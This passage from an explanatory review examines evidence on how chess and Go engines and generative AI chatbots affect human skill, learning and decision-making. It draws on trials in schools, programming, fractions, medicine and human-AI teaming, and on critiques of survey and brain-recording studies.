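Chess engines that learned by playing themselves, as AlphaGo's successors learned Go, did not visibly improve top players' scores on this measure. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called one of these engines, AlphaZero, his "hero" and went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, but by this measure he had played slightly better in 2012 and 2013. The top players' scores fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or because faster games had become common.

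Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less left to learn. Older chess engines had already overtaken them in the 2000s, and the new ones were only slightly stronger. Go programs went from losing easily to professionals to beating them within about a year. The studies also looked at different parts of the game. Bilalić's team left out the first ten moves because top players know them by heart, while the Go studies found the largest gain in the opening.

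Engine scores in both games are also limited because they usually rate a move on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply (*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, a study of professional chess players). A risky move that would confuse a tired human therefore counts as a mistake, even if it wins the game.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

A chess engine shows which move is best but not why. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to human players and teach them to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

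Researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for activity patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it helped another program choose moves and contained something missing from human games. They then collected positions in which AlphaZero used each remaining pattern. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

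Four leading grandmasters tried to solve selected chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. They found AlphaZero's move more often than before, which suggests that experts can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered. But the study compared only four people with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers tested whether the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, and have not shown that the lessons helped anyone win a tournament game.

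Weaker players may find such ideas harder to use. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's high evaluation of a position often depends on precise follow-up moves that most people could not find. An amateur who copies the first move may do worse than with a simpler plan.

### Uniform play, memorising and cheating

Many players fear that studying with the same engines will make them all play the same way. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper about chess programs that imitate individual players, 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. The survey measured only opinion, and the Go data partly suggest the opposite. Professionals' games departed from known sequences sooner, when they should have followed them for longer if everyone had adopted the same few openings. However, players could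 still be combining the same fashionable patterns in a different order, which the measure would count as new.

Engines may also reward players for memorising more. A player who has prepared 20 moves at home with a computer can reach a good position without judging anything at the board. The tests in Go show that memory cannot explain all of the improvement, but they do not show how much of their working time professionals now spend memorising, or what they would otherwise do with it.

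Study has also become less sociable. Professionals used to replay their games together and argue about the mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said this had become "almost meaningless" now that a program shows how each move affects a player's chances of winning. He also said that training with a program gave him "limitless help", so he evidently thought the benefit outweighed the loss.

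The evidence for cheating is much stronger. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online Go match against a leading player, and confessed two months later. Shin, Kim and Kim found that she lost an average of 1.02 points per move over the first 50 moves she played in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other games. They also report that the website Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using engines, and had caught 42 grandmasters in total. However, cheating is unlikely to explain the rise in Go, because the rise began in 2017, while professionals still usually played face to face, and Choi's data end before the pandemic moved matches online.

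### Why the conditions favour learning

The ban on engines during play probably matters most. A Go professional who relied entirely on the program at home would soon lose games, whereas the accountants whose software calculated depreciation could forget the rules for seven years without anyone noticing. The incentive changes when tournaments allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess and in tournaments where they could use engines, and found that engines made traditional human chess skills obsolete in those tournaments.

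Players also get unusually good feedback. They can commit to a move, ask the program for a better one and see the difference within seconds. Feedback probably also helped the Leeds doctors improve, but they had to wait for an operation or a discharge to learn whether they had been right. A game ends with a clear result, and the program can identify the move that lost it. Professionals have a strong reason to pay attention, since their income and ranking depend on playing better.

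Chess and Go provide almost no evidence about whether people can catch a program's errors. Players receive no suggestions during a match, so they cannot follow a wrong one, and the programs are so much stronger than people that disagreeing with them is usually a mistake. The programs can still be wrong, and Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that deliberately altered positions can mislead AlphaZero. A professional who has learned a great deal from such a program might still accept its answer in one of those positions.

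## Generative AI and the first controlled evidence

A Go professional who studies with a program still has to play the match alone, but people who use a chatbot for homework, programming or medical questions can usually keep it open, so they may never find out how well they would do without it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a form of generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. The same chatbot can write an essay, solve an equation and suggest a diagnosis.

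In the most useful experiments so far, researchers gave a generative AI system to some participants, chosen at random, and then tested everyone without it. Nearly all the participants were learning or practising something basic, so these experiments are better evidence about never-skilling than about experts losing long-held skills.

### Maths practice in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, the students practised in three groups. One group had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Everyone then took a test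 without AI.

According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the open chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test. If the control group had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

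*Designing Against Deskilling* notes in its review of earlier work that the students with the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less. They asked for a solution at least once in most of their conversations.

Because students did not choose their own group, this is strong evidence that the open chatbot held them back. It is less clear what protected the students who used GPT Tutor. The tutor withheld answers and also had the teachers' input, and the experiment did not test these features separately. Students with the tutor did far better in practice than those without a chatbot, but no better on the test. Calculators had a similar effect on arithmetic. Pupils who used them did much better with a calculator, and about as well as other pupils when tested without one.

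### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 adults who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

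The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large, but it is unlikely to be zero. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

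The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. A programmer who can't find the mistake in a short piece of code will also struggle to find one in an assistant's code, so losing this skill could make people worse at catching AI errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

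| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
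| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest and learned least. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so these people may have asked so often because they found the tasks hard. The groups are also tiny. Even those who asked only about concepts did no better than the control group, so the table suggests ways to avoid a loss more than ways to gain from AI.

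The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and some people spent several minutes composing a single request. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, which need fewer instructions and do more of the work, but they expect the loss to be greater with them.

### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

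The AI group had done better than the control group on the first 12 problems, but it solved only 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the control group. It also skipped more of them (20% against 11%). Part of this gap was probably an artefact of excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by copying from GPT-5, so more of them remained in the AI group.

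In the second experiment the researchers fixed this by giving everyone a short test before introducing the AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap had shrunk from 17 points to six but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping no longer was. In the third experiment, 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. After losing the assistant, the AI group got 76% right, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

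The researchers think people who get instant answers come to find unaided work unusually slow and effortful, and so give up sooner. That is plausible, but the participants lost the assistant without warning moments before the final test, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Some may have been annoyed, and annoyance would wear off much faster than the effects of a lack of practice. A test a day or a week later could distinguish the two.

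Some people in the control groups may also have cheated. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The fraction and reading experiments relied on asking people not to use AI. A control participant who opened a chatbot at the start could have kept using it to the end, which would make the control group look better than it was.

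In the second experiment, the AI group also reported how they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI, mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI, did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% |

People who asked the assistant for answers scored 24 points lower than the 37 who ignored it, but asking for answers probably does not explain the whole gap. The 37 also scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group got any help, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but it consisted of three easy problems and could not have distinguished good participants from very good ones. Prior skill may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked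 for hints.

### When people had to ask for the answer

*Designing Against Deskilling* also tested 704 British adults on fraction problems and found no clear harm from AI alone. The AI assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if the participant asked for it. After ten practice problems, everyone took a six-question test without AI. The table compares the main results of the experiments so far.

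| Task | People compared | While the AI group had AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, open chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | 48% more problems solved | 17% lower score |
| School maths, tutor | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | 127% more problems solved | No difference |
| New programming library | 52 | No clear time saving | 50% against 67% |
| Fractions, GPT-5 | 305 | More problems solved | 57% against 74% |
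| Fractions, GPT-5, with a test beforehand | 585 | More problems solved | 71% against 77% |
| Reading, GPT-5 | 168 | More questions answered correctly | 76% against 89% |
| Fractions, answers on request | 283 | 77% solved against 68% | 62% against 65% |

The researchers suggest that having to ask for an answer discouraged people from seeking one. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in the second GPT-5 experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get one. Their explanation may be right, but the two results do not really conflict. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but the corrected GPT-5 experiment had found a difference of only 0.2. A true loss of six points would fit both studies.

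They also tried two ways of changing how people used the assistant. After every practice problem, some participants received a short feedback note on how they had just used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for on the next problem. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the whole answer. A further group received both the notes and the points.

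People with feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12% of the problems, compared with 16% for those without it. They were about as likely as people with the plain assistant to ask for at least one answer, but less likely to ask again on the next problem. On the final test they solved roughly 65% of the problems, compared with 60% for people who had AI but no feedback. The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it had no significant effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores. The points had no cash value, so a real payment might have worked better.

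The benefit for test scores is promising but uncertain. The researchers had predicted an improvement in advance and tested only for that. The result would have fallen just short of significance in the usual two-sided test. Feedback also only brought people back to about the level of the control group, who had scored 65% without any AI.

Wu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their logic puzzles, where the group with cheap hints seemed to improve less than the group with none. In the final phase all groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group. The share of time people had spent working before asking for a hint weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they had asked for did not. This correlation may not be causal, since people who enjoy puzzles may both work longer before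 asking and improve more. If the link is causal, a tool that made users attempt a problem before helping them would protect their skills better than one that limited the number of hints.

### Gains that disappear with the tool

Several other studies found that people neither lost nor gained skill. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which AI improved people's Facebook posts and performance reviews, but not the ones they later wrote by themselves. In another, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a meta-analysis of coding studies which found that generative AI raised productivity during use but had no significant effect on learning.

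Some results are favourable. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes research in which AI tutors built on good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class, and AI-written hints taught maths about as well as hints from human tutors. These are the best signs so far that generative AI can improve people's skills, or at least replace human help where it is scarce.

Hint-only tutors have practical drawbacks, however. The same review reports that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people get round the restrictions when an ordinary chatbot is available. A school can choose which tutor pupils use in class, but most pupils can open another chatbot at home. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions, but students can switch them off.

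### AI tutors in schools and universities

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors over weeks or months of ordinary teaching, with conflicting results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. The stronger pupils gained most.

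In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used online exercises from Khan Academy, an educational charity, with an AI tutor attached. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small, similar to those from the exercises alone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

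The trials differed in so many ways that nobody can yet say which difference mattered. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so pupils did use the tutor, and extra help may benefit pupils more where they have less of it. Google has a commercial interest in that result. In Tennessee, the tutor probably did little good or harm if pupils rarely opened it. The university result is the most worrying because it concerns grades for a whole course, though grades measure unaided skill less directly than a test that everyone takes without AI. Together, the trials make it hard to defend a general claim that AI tutors help or harm learning.

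### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

Students eventually have to work without the tool, but a doctor may be able to consult a chatbot about every patient, so what matters is how good their decisions are together. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosed written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. As Sánchez reports, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

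The doctors had access to GPT-4, which did much better than they did, but they barely benefited. They evidently did not follow it blindly, since copying its answers would have raised their scores. The comparison favors the model, because the cases were complete written summaries and GPT-4 did not have to question or examine a patient. The Leeds abdominal pain program had also depended on doctors for that work.

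GPT-4 came out in 2023 and later models are far stronger, so the trial as a measure of what AI can do is now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about doctors has had mixed support. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors patient cases and asked them to decide what to do next. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. Sánchez's October 2026 review found no other randomised trial of this kind on diagnosis itself, though it covered only peer-reviewed work and did not aim to be exhaustive.

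Wrong advice is a separate danger. Sánchez also describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had received training in AI. Doctors who know that a system can be wrong may still not know which of its answers are wrong. The trial's result resembles what happened to radiologists who saw false suggestions about mammograms, and to Skitka's students after they had learned about automation bias.

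Patients seem to get even less from a chatbot's knowledge. In 2025 Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing the right kind of care.

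Much of the information was lost in the conversation. Many people described only some of the symptoms, and some omitted a correct condition from their answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it. People searching the internet have a similar problem judging which page fits their case, and they also gained little in Levine and Mehrotra's research. The chatbots in Bean's trial are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But researchers would have to test that with real users, since the older models already scored well when tested alone.

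### When people and AI beat the better of the two

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that the doctors' result was not unusual. It covered 106 experiments on people working with many kinds of AI. Margondai and colleagues report its results in units similar to standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
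| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but people made the result worse when the AI was already better than they were. The arithmetic of aided accuracy explains why. With *a* again as the AI's accuracy, *c* as the share of its errors that the user corrects and *w* as the share of its right answers that the user spoils, the two together beat the AI alone only if

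*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To improve on the answers of a system that is 60% accurate, a user has to correct its errors at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. The ratio has to exceed 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. Someone whose judgement has not changed can therefore go from improving a system's answers to making them worse just because the system has become more accurate.

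Most of these experiments used simple programs from before today's chatbots, and their results varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options. Results were significantly better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, which is closer to how many people use chatbots. In their 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues still treated the Vaccaro study as the largest synthesis.

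Other experiments show that the effect of AI assistance depends heavily on the task. Management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than consultants without it when the work suited the AI. On a problem chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. In another study, recruiters given a better AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

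People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. But the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions of AI's benefits, in programming or any other field.

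### Surveys and brain recordings

Several widely reported claims that AI is eroding people's thinking rest on much weaker evidence. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey in which 319 people gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically. But a person who sensibly trusts AI with an easy task will also think less critically about it, and the survey did not test anyone's ability.

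*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* followed students and staff at a German university for six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round and no control group. By the end, nearly all used AI every day. They solved 95% of the simplest problems and 48% of the most complex ones, but the gap mainly shows that the complex problems were harder.

The best-known example is a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity in the brains of people writing essays. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design. Over four months, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions, some using a chatbot, some a search engine and some neither. Those with a chatbot showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from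 the essay they had just finished.

Neither result is surprising. People who let a chatbot write their sentences do less writing and will remember fewer of those sentences, much as people remember less of what they expect a computer to save. The recordings show brain activity during the task, and less activity during an easier task isn't damage. To find a lasting effect, the researchers needed to see how people wrote after they stopped using the chatbot. Only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched conditions, far too few for a firm conclusion. A 2026 critique by Kohrs and colleagues also identified problems in the study's analysis and reporting.

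### What is new about generative AI

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can do the whole task, and researchers have tested this difference better than any other between chatbots and older tools. Students in Bastani's study did worse after using a chatbot that would solve whole problems for them, but not after using a tutor that gave hints. The tutor differed in other ways too, but the programming and fraction experiments also suggest that doing the whole task for students is harmful. The harm seems to come from skipping the practice, as it did for the children who read multiplication answers off a calculator.

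A chatbot can also explain its answers fluently, which an autopilot cannot. People could learn from a good explanation, or it could make them feel that they understand something they could not do themselves. There is some evidence for both. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which explanations from an interactive assistant supported learning better than answers alone, but the students in Bastani's study did not notice that they had learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, the programmers who used AI both learned less than the control group and reported learning less.

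Nobody has properly tested the effect of relying on one tool for many kinds of task. A driver who depends on GPS still practises arithmetic and writing, but someone could use the same chatbot for nearly all their mental work. The experiments that took the AI away mostly covered one kind of task in a single session or a few. The tutor trials lasted longer but covered only schoolwork and university courses. None of these studies can show whether a person who stops practising many skills at once loses something more general, such as the patience to work on a hard problem. The higher skip rates after 15 minutes with GPT-5 are a reason to look for such an effect over months.

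AI models are improving faster than researchers can follow the people who use them. Better models give fewer wrong answers, but they can also do more of the work that learners need to practise, and they give users less reason to check. The experiments with fractions and puzzles cannot show how users would respond to rare mistakes, because the researchers made sure the assistants were right. A useful next experiment would have people work for several months with an assistant that is almost always correct, then give them a few wrong answers before taking the assistant away.
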